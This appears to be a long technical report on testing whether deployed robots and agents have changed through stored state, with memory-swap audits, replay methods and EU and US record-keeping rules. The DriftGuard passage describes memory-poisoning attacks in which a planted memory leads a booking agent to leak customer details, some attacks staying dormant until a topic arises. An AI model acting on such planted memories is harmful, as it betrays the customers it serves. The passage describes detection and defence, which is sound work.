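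Checking whether a trained policy's surroundings have changed requires a test task that depends on what the policy sees. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend laying an earlier picture over the live camera view to put objects back in the same starting positions. They retested a shirt-folding policy after people had reorganised the lab. From the same starting positions, the policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation and failed all 8 afterwards. If its success rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 500 times.

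The team suspected that the surroundings had changed. A reference task cannot confirm this if the robot stores state, because that state may also have changed between the two dates.

### Fresh and accumulated state side by side

To tell learning from a changed world, the operator can run the system's state at delivery and its present state on the same robot, in the same scene, on the same day. In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a suitable procedure to compare differently trained policies. For each starting arrangement of the objects, they ran every policy in random order before moving on to the next arrangement. The robot's operator did not know which policy was running. Changes in the light, wear on the robot and the operator's attention therefore affected all the policies about equally.

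Every run changes the robot's state, so an operator comparing the delivery state with the present state should load a clean copy of the one being tested before each run. Otherwise, the "fresh" robot will gain experience during the test. If the robot is not reset between jobs, fifty jobs in a row may provide closer to one independent result than fifty. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that jobs within one run depend on what earlier jobs left behind, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty.

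Small differences take many runs to detect. According to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, practical constraints often limit tests of robot arms to between 10 and 60 trials. Their own method lets the evaluator check the evidence after each pair of runs and stop as soon as there is enough. The evidence X starts at 1, and each pair changes it:

X ← X × (1 + ξ × (score with delivery state − score with present state))

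Scores run from 0 to 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, controls how much each pair can change X, and the method sets it using earlier pairs only. If ξ stays at 0.5, X grows by half when only the delivery state succeeds, halves when only the present state succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If the delivery state is no better, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks. With ξ at 0.5, eight pairs in favour of the delivery state and none against would bring X to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6.

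If the true success rates were 98% and 93%, this would take roughly 200 pairs on average, or 400 runs. Few operators could do that by hand. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automated such tests for simple tabletop tasks. One network detects whether the robot has succeeded, a separate policy puts the objects back, and the system alerts a person if it gets stuck. It completed about 500 runs a day and needed help about three times. Partial credit for unfinished tasks can also reduce the number of runs needed, because each run then gives Snyder and colleagues' method more information.

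### A two-by-two example

Suppose a company has used a warehouse robot for a year and changed the shelf layout during that time. The operator rebuilds part of the old layout in a test area, then tests both of the robot's states in the old and new layouts. These success rates are invented.

| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery state | 98% | 90% |
| Present state | 93% | 97% |

In normal service, the operator has seen only the 98% at delivery and the 97% now, which looks like no change. The other two figures show two large effects that nearly cancel. The new layout lowered the delivery state's score by 8 points, and the robot's experience has since raised the score in that layout by 7. In the old layout, the same experience lowers the score by 5 points. Nobody would notice this loss until the company moved the robot to a branch that still had the old shelves.

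The robot has learned something, because the results within each column differ and only the state has changed. But the table doesn't determine how much of the one-point fall is due to learning, because the effect of the state depends on the layout. If we change the layout first (−8) and the state second (+7), the effect of learning is +7. If we change the state first (−5) and the layout second (+4), it is −5. The total is −1 in both cases.

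The table also shows why an operator should not reset a robot just because it has learned something. A reset would restore the approved behaviour but cut the success rate in the present layout from 97% to 90%.

Wear has apparently had no effect here, since the delivery state still scores 98% in the old layout after a year. If it now scored 94%, worn hardware would be a likely cause. The operator could then copy the present state to a new robot of the same model. If the new robot shows the same change in behaviour, the change comes from the state; otherwise it comes from the old robot's body. Calibration values complicate this test, because one robot's values may be wrong for another.

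### Replaying recorded inputs

Often nobody can rebuild the old setting. An engineer can instead run the policy on the same recorded images and instructions, once with each state, and compare the actions it outputs. No robot has to move.

Such a replay is reliable only for the next action, because the rest of the recording shows what followed the original action, and the policy may have chosen a different one. *AETHER* (2026) measured the effect with four programs that plan a car's route in simulated traffic. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, because recorded vehicles drove into a car that had left its original path. Letting the other vehicles react cut the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. The number of collisions that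 were the planner's fault did not change significantly.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that a test on recordings puts a system in situations that an expert driver reached, not those its own driving would lead to. The test may also mark down a choice that differs from the expert's but is equally good. *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly treats agreement with recorded data as a diagnostic, not a replacement for trials on the robot.

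A recording can also leave out something that affected the original decision. Many robots use ROS 2, software that passes messages between a robot's programs, and the timing of those messages can vary. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, give the example of a planner that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, based on the latest objects a detector has found. If the detector runs slightly late, the planner uses the second camera image instead of the third. The command may then differ even though the code and images are the same. An engineer who replayed only the images could mistake the difference for an effect of memory. Huang and colleagues remove the variation by making every program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times.

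### The Counterfactual Memory Audit

Swapping a robot's memory can show that the memory affects its actions without showing that the robot uses it correctly. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) introduces the Counterfactual Memory Audit to test both. In the paper's main example, a simulated robot picks up a block from one of several trays and later has to return it. By then both candidate trays are empty, so the robot can identify the right one only from memory.

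The audit has four steps:

1. The researchers create two pasts from the task's normal movements. The block comes from tray A in one and tray B in the other, and the policy's memory records each past in the usual way.
2. They bring both pasts to the same present. They check that the images, joint readings, instruction, controller settings and clocks are identical, and exclude any pair that fails.
3. They run the frozen policy once with each memory and the same random seed, so that chance cannot cause a difference.
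4. They save both actions and score each one twice, first as if A were the right tray and then as if B were. The policy receives no information about the scoring.

The scores correspond to four increasingly strict questions. The table gives results for returning the block ("Put Back") and for a late stage of a task in which the robot swaps two blocks among three trays ("Swap").

| Level | Question | Put Back | Swap |
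|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Does changing the memory change the action? | In all 64 pairs | In all 24 pairs |
| Choice | Does the action lead to the tray that the memory indicates? | 72.9% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Value | Does the right memory bring the block closer to the right tray? | Yes (0.185) | No (−0.019) |
| Reliability | Is the choice right with both memories and every random seed? | In 20 of 64 pairs | In 0 of 24 pairs |

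The value compares the progress that each memory produces:

value = ½ × [(progress towards A with memory A − progress towards A with memory B) + (progress towards B with memory B − progress towards B with memory A)]

If both memories lead to the same movement, the terms cancel and the value is zero.

In the Swap task, the policy moved slightly differently with each memory but always headed for the same tray. It was right for one memory and wrong for the other, so it scored exactly 50%. An engineer who measured only the difference between the actions would have concluded that the memory was working.

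Reliability in the Put Back task is a demanding standard because the policy must choose correctly for both memories in a pair, with all three seeds. If the six choices were independent and each had a 72.9% chance of being right, about 10 of the 64 pairs would pass. Twenty passed because the errors were concentrated at one of the four tray positions, where the policy chose correctly only 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% at each of the others. The cause is unknown because the researchers did not vary the position separately.

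The same policy had completed the Put Back task in 20 of 20 ordinary runs and the Swap task in 19 of 20. One possible reason for the gap is that a robot can correct a poor early movement when it plans again. The audit also uses constructed moments, without estimating how often they arise in normal work. Zhang and colleagues could not recreate the exact Swap situations in ordinary runs.

They also checked whether any difference in the past would have had the same effect. In 48 further pairs, the robot took one of two irrelevant detours before reaching the same present situation. It chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other, so which detour it took made almost no difference.

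### Changing the memory during a task

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the memory partway through a run and let the robot continue. When they reloaded the robot's own history, it succeeded in 48 of 48 continuations with one policy and 47 of 48 with another, which shows that the replacement procedure itself did little harm. When they loaded a history from a run with the opposite target, the robot went to that target in all 96 continuations, 48 per policy.

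A very small part of the memory can have a large effect. For the Swap task, one policy keeps a 4,096-byte entry called the anchor and a window of 30 recent observations. The researchers cleared this memory partway through 36 runs, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored all, some or none of it.

| Treatment | Successful runs (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Memory never cleared | 26 |
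| Cleared, nothing restored | 6 |
| Cleared, anchor restored | 20 |
| Cleared, whole memory rebuilt | 20 |

After a mid-task reset, the window of recent observations refilled by itself, but the policy saved a new anchor from the wrong point in the task. Restoring the original anchor, which makes up only about 3% of the memory, raised the success rate by 38.9 percentage points. A mid-task reset can therefore cause failures itself, so a reset test should start at the beginning of a task.

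The results were much worse on a real two-armed robot, using versions of the policy retrained for its arms. In 32 attempts to put a block back, the robot chose the correct tray 6 times and the wrong tray 6 times, and mostly made no clear choice. It completed the movement in 9 attempts, 5 of them at the wrong tray. In a second task, which required remembering an object lifted earlier, it completed 10 of 32 attempts and chose wrongly in 5. In neither task did the robot get all four attempts right for any of the eight pairs.

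The physical test also shows how hard memory swaps are to use outside a simulator. Changing the random seed altered the joint movements about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. Recalculating the saved actions on a computer gave identical results, but the arm did not reliably move in the same direction when the researchers repeated a run. In 16 comparisons with matched seeds, swapping the memory shifted the arm's movement towards the newly remembered tray 3 times and away from it 3 times. An operator who ran each state only once or twice would probably learn nothing from such a robot.

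These memories covered a single task, and the designers wanted the policy to use them, so the audit is not evidence of unintended learning. However, an operator could apply the same steps to a robot's state at delivery and its state after a year of experience.

### Finding the responsible memory

Once a swap has shown that the state is responsible, the operator still has to find out which part of it. This is easier with text-based agents because their memories are separate pieces of writing. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights and retrieves five memories before paying. One memory looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, while another looks suspicious but is harmless. Only changing the routine-looking memory stops the agent from leaking the customer's details.

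Pan and colleagues identify such memories with paired replays. Both replays start just before the agent acts and use the same random seed. In the first, the agent keeps its original memories. In the second, a language model has removed the suspect instruction from one memory but kept its useful facts. The researchers record whether the edit changes the next action, prevents an attack, prevents a breach of the rules or makes a failed task succeed. Because two runs can still differ by chance, they repeat each pair three times and take the majority result.

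An agent that retrieves five memories needs five extra replays at every step, which is too slow during normal use. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict the results of the replays from the information available beforehand. For one of the three agents they tested, the table compares this model with Claude Opus 5, a general language model given a few worked examples. The results are for a setting where the smaller model wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories.

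| Test set | Share of memories that caused drift | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% |

Because harmful memories are rare, most of the flagged ones are harmless. Among 1,000 memories like those in MPBench, about 41 would cause drift. DriftGuard would catch 23 of them and wrongly flag about 96 others. The system rewrites flagged memories instead of deleting them, but too many false alarms still do harm. When Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that the system rewrote nearly every memory, the agents' task success rate collapsed on all three benchmarks tested. With a threshold chosen on separate data, rewriting reduced the attack success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% on one benchmark, where the planted memories stayed dormant until a particular topic came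 up. The system added about 1.5 seconds to each task, while direct replay was roughly 20 times slower.

The figures in the table measure how well the small model predicts the replays, so they do not measure errors in the replays. An operator investigating a past incident usually has time to run the replays directly.

Changing one memory at a time will miss effects that several memories share. The hospital robot that avoids lift B has dozens of records of successful trips in lift A. Removing any one of them would change nothing, so each would look harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tested only agents that use software tools, mostly with memories an attacker had planted, and did not test habits that had built up in ordinary work.

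### Restoring only part of the state

An engineer may also reset the wrong part of the state. In Tallam's experiment with a text-based agent, restoring the agent's original self-description file but not its memory left 68% of the change in place. The decisiveness scores from the experiment's four conditions form another two-by-two table.

| | No memories | Memories formed under the edited file |
|---|---|---|
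| Original file | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Edited file | 7.0 | 7.0 |

While the edited file was in place, the memories made no difference to the score, so an engineer who tested them then would have concluded they were harmless. They changed the score by 3.4 points only after the original file was restored. Anyone who read the file at that point would have found it correct, although the agent no longer behaved as the file described.

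This experiment was small (five tasks, one model family, a model as judge) and had no condition with neutral memories, so some of the effect may have come from giving the agent more text. The experiment on memory-induced tool drift controlled for this by subtracting the effect of neutral memories.

A later pilot by Tallam used ten tasks and two small models from different companies, and replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer. After Tallam restored the original file, about 80% of the distance remained in both models. But the memories in this pilot were 50 general technical questions and answers, unrelated to the edited file, so the result may show only that any added text changes a model's answers. The pilot also compared the original agent's answers only with themselves, so it did not measure how much two ordinary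 answers differ. Tallam plans a larger study with filler text of the same length as the memories.

### What the tests can miss

A robot that behaves the same after a reset may still have learned something, because the reset may have missed some of the state. A motor controller may keep its own settings, or a remote server may send the old map back as soon as the robot reconnects. Restarting Spirit, for example, did not clear its flash memory. Copying the robot's entire storage is safer than choosing files by hand, although it still leaves out anything on other machines.

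If the earlier behaviour returns, the state was probably responsible. But the state may have changed through running time alone, as the Patriot's clock did, so the operator should also test a system that has run equally long but done different work.

The result of a memory swap can also depend on the test situation. In *Present but Not Remembered* (2026), earlier camera images affected the actions of three frozen VLAs only when the current image was almost completely lost, because the earlier images otherwise added almost no information. A swap tested with a clear view could therefore show no effect even if the robot's memory changes its behaviour when something blocks the camera. An operator should also test both memory states with a partly covered lens and with the disturbances that have caused failures before.

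Clearing the state can also remove adaptation that the designers wanted. Wiping the robot hand's running state, for example, slowed its next flip of the cube. A full reset is therefore useful for diagnosis but can be a poor repair. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective method for text-based agents. It traces which later conclusions and actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps those that have independent support, and redoes only the affected steps. For the hospital robot, this would mean removing the rule about lift B and any plans based on it, while keeping the map of the corridors.

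### Cases from the field

The rover Spirit is a case of unintended learning only in a broad sense. A brief search of published reports found no confirmed case in a deployed robot running a trained policy.

Some robots have long public records. *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, by Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, analyses the failures of Lindsey, a robot that covered more than 1,300 kilometres in a museum over several years. The paper concentrates on failures that people nearby could help to resolve, rather than on whether the robot's responses changed with experience.

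Strange behaviour can also have an ordinary cause. In 2017, a security robot fell into a fountain in Washington and became known as the "suicidal robot". Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*, reported that the manufacturer had recovered data from its black box and said the robot skidded on loose bricks after its program failed to detect the uneven surface. That explanation involves no learning, though it comes from a company with an interest in calling the accident isolated.

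The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that unintended learning is rare. Confirming a case would require copies of the robot's state from before and after the change, but technicians often restart a misbehaving robot, which erases its running state before anyone can test it.

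## Records and checks required of fielded machines

A robot whose behaviour has changed is much easier to investigate with dated copies of its state, and a legal duty could ensure that someone keeps them. The rules for factory machines, high-risk AI, autonomous weapons and medical devices all require some checks or records, but none expressly requires such copies. Their requirements mostly concern new software versions, which a frozen system doesn't have.

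### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Machines already on the market under the directive before that date may stay there, so most robots now at work do not have to meet the new design requirements. The regulation covers new warehouse robots but excludes military machines, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and most household appliances, usually including robot vacuum cleaners.

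Section 1.2.1 of its third annex sets requirements for control systems. Some apply to every machine, and others only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy.

| Duty | Machines it applies to |
|---|---|
| Prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning | All |
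| Log interventions and new versions of the safety software, for five years after each upload | All |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving |
| Record data on the decisions of software that performs a safety function, and keep the data for a year | Self-evolving |
| Allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | Self-evolving |

The first duty matters most for frozen systems because it covers settings that a machine changes by itself, whether or not it uses machine learning. For example, the gripper's force rises by 5m newtons after slips. If its maker found that a force above 12 N could shatter a glass and injure someone, the maker would have to stop m from rising above 0.4. The duty does not cover harmless changes, such as a hospital robot starting to avoid lift B.

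The five-year log would be little help in explaining why a robot with fixed weights changed its behaviour. If nobody uploads new safety software, the log contains no new versions, so an investigator can rule out a safety software update but cannot use the log to find the actual cause.

The one-year record is more informative, but it covers only safety decisions and may not go back far enough. For example, if a robot's safety software gradually starts to brake later for people and an inspector asks for the data after 18 months, the maker only has to have kept the last 12. The inspector may therefore be unable to see how the robot braked when it was new. Both records exist solely to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements. The section gives operators no right to use them to diagnose a fault.

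A machine must also collect evidence of any modification to its software "or its configuration", which comes closer to a record of stored state. If a stored wheel circumference counts as configuration, a robot that lowers it from 500 to 490 millimetres would have to record the change. But the requirement appears under the heading "Protection against corruption" and seems aimed mainly at tampering, so it may not cover values that a robot updates in normal work.

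The maker's risk assessment has a similar gap. It must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. That requirement does not cover unintended learning, although the maker must still consider other foreseeable hazards. The regulation also requires makers to let users test the safety functions where applicable, and to supply any special equipment the tests need. An operator could repeat these tests every few months and compare the results with those from the day of delivery.

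### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and the meaning affects who has to check a machine before sale. A European Parliament summary lists six product categories that need assessment by an outside body. Two of them are safety components and built-in systems that have self-evolving behaviour, use machine learning and perform a safety function. It is unclear whether a trained network that detects people and stops a warehouse robot's wheels needs this assessment if the maker freezes its weights before sale.

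The testing and certification company Intertek thinks a safety component can count as self-evolving even if its network stopped learning before sale. Its *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that the risk comes from how a network acquired its behaviour. A trained network can respond unpredictably to new situations even when its weights are fixed. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components are self-evolving. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if more products needed them.

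The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) takes a narrower view in a set of slides. It excludes systems that cannot learn or evolve and systems programmed only to perform particular automated functions. It also seems to exclude systems whose training is complete.

The wording of the regulation supports the narrow view. It refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards that arise from its evolution during its lifecycle, which would be odd if all the evolution took place before sale. But Intertek points out that few products update their weights in use. If the two categories included only those products, they would cover almost nothing.

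Other legal texts help only indirectly. Mücke and Hubert (2025) consider a similar question under the EU's AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that may adapt after deployment. They conclude that YOLO, a widely used object detector, is not adaptive if its makers train it once, offline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, includes a list of codes for assessment bodies that gives "AI systems that learn from their environment" a separate code from systems that process images. Lawmakers apparently see learning from the environment as a distinct technology, but the list doesn't interpret the Machinery Regulation.

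The European Commission is preparing a guide that may settle the question. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports on its news page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that an expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against corruption and the five-year log. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

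Both readings leave out stored state. A person detector without memory is hard to call self-evolving in any ordinary sense. But if a detector adjusts its sensitivity using a memory of past alarms, its behaviour evolves after sale, and Osborne Clarke's exception for systems that cannot learn should not apply to it. A hand-written rule like the gripper's would probably fall outside both categories because it does not use machine learning, but the ban on hazardous changes to settings would still apply.

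### The AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main duties to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" can therefore affect a robot's status under both laws. Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for.

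A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify risks. Makers and the organisations that use the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Makers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and report serious incidents.

Continuous monitoring could reveal a slow decline that six months of logs would miss, provided the maker measures the behaviour that is changing. It would probably detect a rise in collisions, but it would not detect that a robot had stopped using one lift unless the maker had chosen to count lift journeys.

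The Act also addresses feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after sale. Their makers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The robot that follows its own ruts across a gravel yard does not learn, so this duty does not cover it, though other parts of the Act may.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

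| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

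The amendment also stops most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. For about a year and a half, makers of new machines will therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation without these additions.

The Commission's instructions list the Act's requirements for the systems themselves and its articles on quality management, makers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They omit the article that requires organisations using a high-risk system to monitor it and keep logs. A warehouse company may therefore not have to do either for its robots' safety AI, although it is often the first to notice a change in the robots.

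For systems that the Act still covers directly, the start dates give makers a reason to leave a design unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Makers can also keep selling new units of the same model without taking on the new duties. Drift in a system's stored state, even over years, does not change its design, so drift alone would presumably not bring the system under those duties.

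### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) focuses more on changes in a machine's surroundings. The part of the military that owns a weapon must monitor for changes in its design or operating environment that call for new tests. The aim is to stay confident that the weapon will not attack unintended targets and will resist outside interference. After the first operational tests, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order data to be collected from the system. Any later change to the system needs testing to check that it has not weakened critical safety features.

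These tests must identify any new "operating states", which the directive defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Taken literally, the definition includes the gripper's m, so each new value of m would be a new state to test. It also includes thousands of activations in a recurrent network, which nobody could test one by one. The definition was probably meant to cover a short list of modes, such as searching and tracking. The directive's section on testing requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" but does not mention machine learning, so it is unclear whether a change in stored experience counts as a change to the system.

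The directive's wording matters for cases like the Patriot battery at Dhahran, whose program had not changed but which crews ran for days instead of hours. Before some autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must approve them and check that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use. A system like the Patriot might not need this approval, because the directive exempts some human-supervised defences against missile attacks. The general monitoring duty would still apply, but it mentions only design and environment. A tester could reasonably treat long periods in one place as a new environment, though a limit on running hours would be clearer.

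The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so a military delivery robot could develop the same habits as a civilian one without being subject to any of these rules.

### Medical devices

The FDA's definition of a locked algorithm excludes devices whose memory affects their answers. The agency's 2019 discussion paper also proposed that makers describe expected changes in advance and monitor how their devices perform in use. In 2022, Congress wrote the first proposal into law, so the FDA can now approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Such a plan covers changes the maker anticipates, which leaves out unintended learning.

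Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues for devices that learn in service. The proposal combines monitoring after approval with standard tests while the device continues to learn. Such tests would also suit a device with fixed weights and a growing memory.

### What each set of rules covers

| Rules | Weights and program | Stored state | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
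| Machinery Regulation | Five-year log of safety software versions | No hazardous changes to settings; perhaps evidence of configuration changes | No duty to record changes |
| AI Act | New duties for older systems after a significant design change | Event logs, but no copies of the state | Monitoring after sale; feedback loops only in systems that keep learning |
| Directive 3000.09 | Tests after any change | Tests of new operating states | Monitoring for changes that call for new tests |
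| FDA | Review of major changes, or a plan approved in advance | A device whose memory alters its results is not locked | Monitoring of performance, as proposed in 2019 |

Weights and programs get the most attention, although they are the parts of a frozen system that do not change. This is partly because they are easy to check with a version number or fingerprint. Deciding which changes in a robot's memory matter is much harder.

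### Testing how a system develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a test at release is not enough for a system that learns in use, even one with fixed weights. Testing every copy after each new experience would be ideal but impractical, because each copy has different experiences. They propose to study the system's *trajectory*, meaning how its behaviour changes over time:

1. Before release, evaluators put many copies of the system through long simulated histories. Some histories imitate ordinary use, and others include deliberate attempts to mislead the system.
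2. At regular intervals, they pause the learning and test what each copy can do and what it tends to do.
3. They use the results to train a monitor that predicts future behaviour from the system's present state and expected inputs.
4. After release, the monitor gives a warning if a copy seems to be heading towards bad behaviour or becoming unpredictable.

The approach works best if small differences between copies stay small. If two grippers start with different values of m and then have the same slips and successes, the gap between those values shrinks by 20% with each grip, so about 11% of it remains after ten grips. In other systems, a tiny difference may grow until the two copies behave differently, much as small errors grow in a long-range weather forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is plausible for systems with large memories. Finding one pair of copies that drifts apart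 proves that the problem exists, but testing can't rule it out, however many pairs stay close.

A system may also settle into one of several lasting habits. The hospital robot avoids lift B because the lift wasn't working one Monday, whereas an identical robot that found it working might use it for years. If one history in 100 leads to a bad habit, a test with 100 independent histories has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. A 95% chance requires 299 histories. This is feasible in a fast simulator but not with real robots if each history lasts a month.

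Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that developers can choose designs that are easier to predict. A developer could use update rules that shrink differences, limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause and undo the learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. These measures would be voluntary, and they leave regulation to future work. They also accept that a general-purpose system might never be fully predictable, but think only experiments can settle this.

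Their paper is an argument and reports no experiments. It is mainly about general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, for which a simulated history is largely text. A robot's simulated history would also need realistic wear, lighting and people, and testers would miss any habit that depends on a detail the simulation leaves out. Even so, the central point seems right for any robot that stores experience. A test at release covers only the robot's state that day, so its later states also need testing unless the maker can show that they stay within safe limits.

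### The cost of keeping records

Suppose a robot works around the clock with two cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video per second. It also records 50 sensor values, 20 times a second, at 4 bytes each, and saves a 100-megabyte copy of its stored state once a day. These figures are invented, but the differences in data volume are typical of those an operator faces when choosing which records to keep.

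| Record | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of stored state | 0.1 GB | 37 GB |
| Sensor values | 0.35 GB | 126 GB |
| Video from both cameras | 108 GB | 39,000 GB |

A year of state copies would fit on an ordinary memory card, but a year of video would fill several large disks. Sending the data elsewhere is harder than storing it. A fleet of 100 such robots would need a constant gigabit per second for video alone. At 200 kilobits per second, the speed of the satellite link described earlier, one state copy would take a little over an hour to send, and one day's video would take 50 days.

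Video also records everyone who passes the robot, and an employer could use it to watch staff. State copies are more private, but a map may still show the layout of someone's home, and a written note may mention that a particular cleaner holds the lift at nine o'clock. The 2026 amendment confirms that EU data-protection law applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act. Data-protection law limits how long companies may keep such data, but anyone looking for slow drift wants to keep it for as long as possible.

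An operator can avoid most of the cost by keeping every state copy but only some of the video. Saving video of the hour before one alarm each week would take about 234 GB a year. The operator would also need a few hours of footage of normal work from the robot's first weeks, because footage of failures alone would not show how the robot used to behave.
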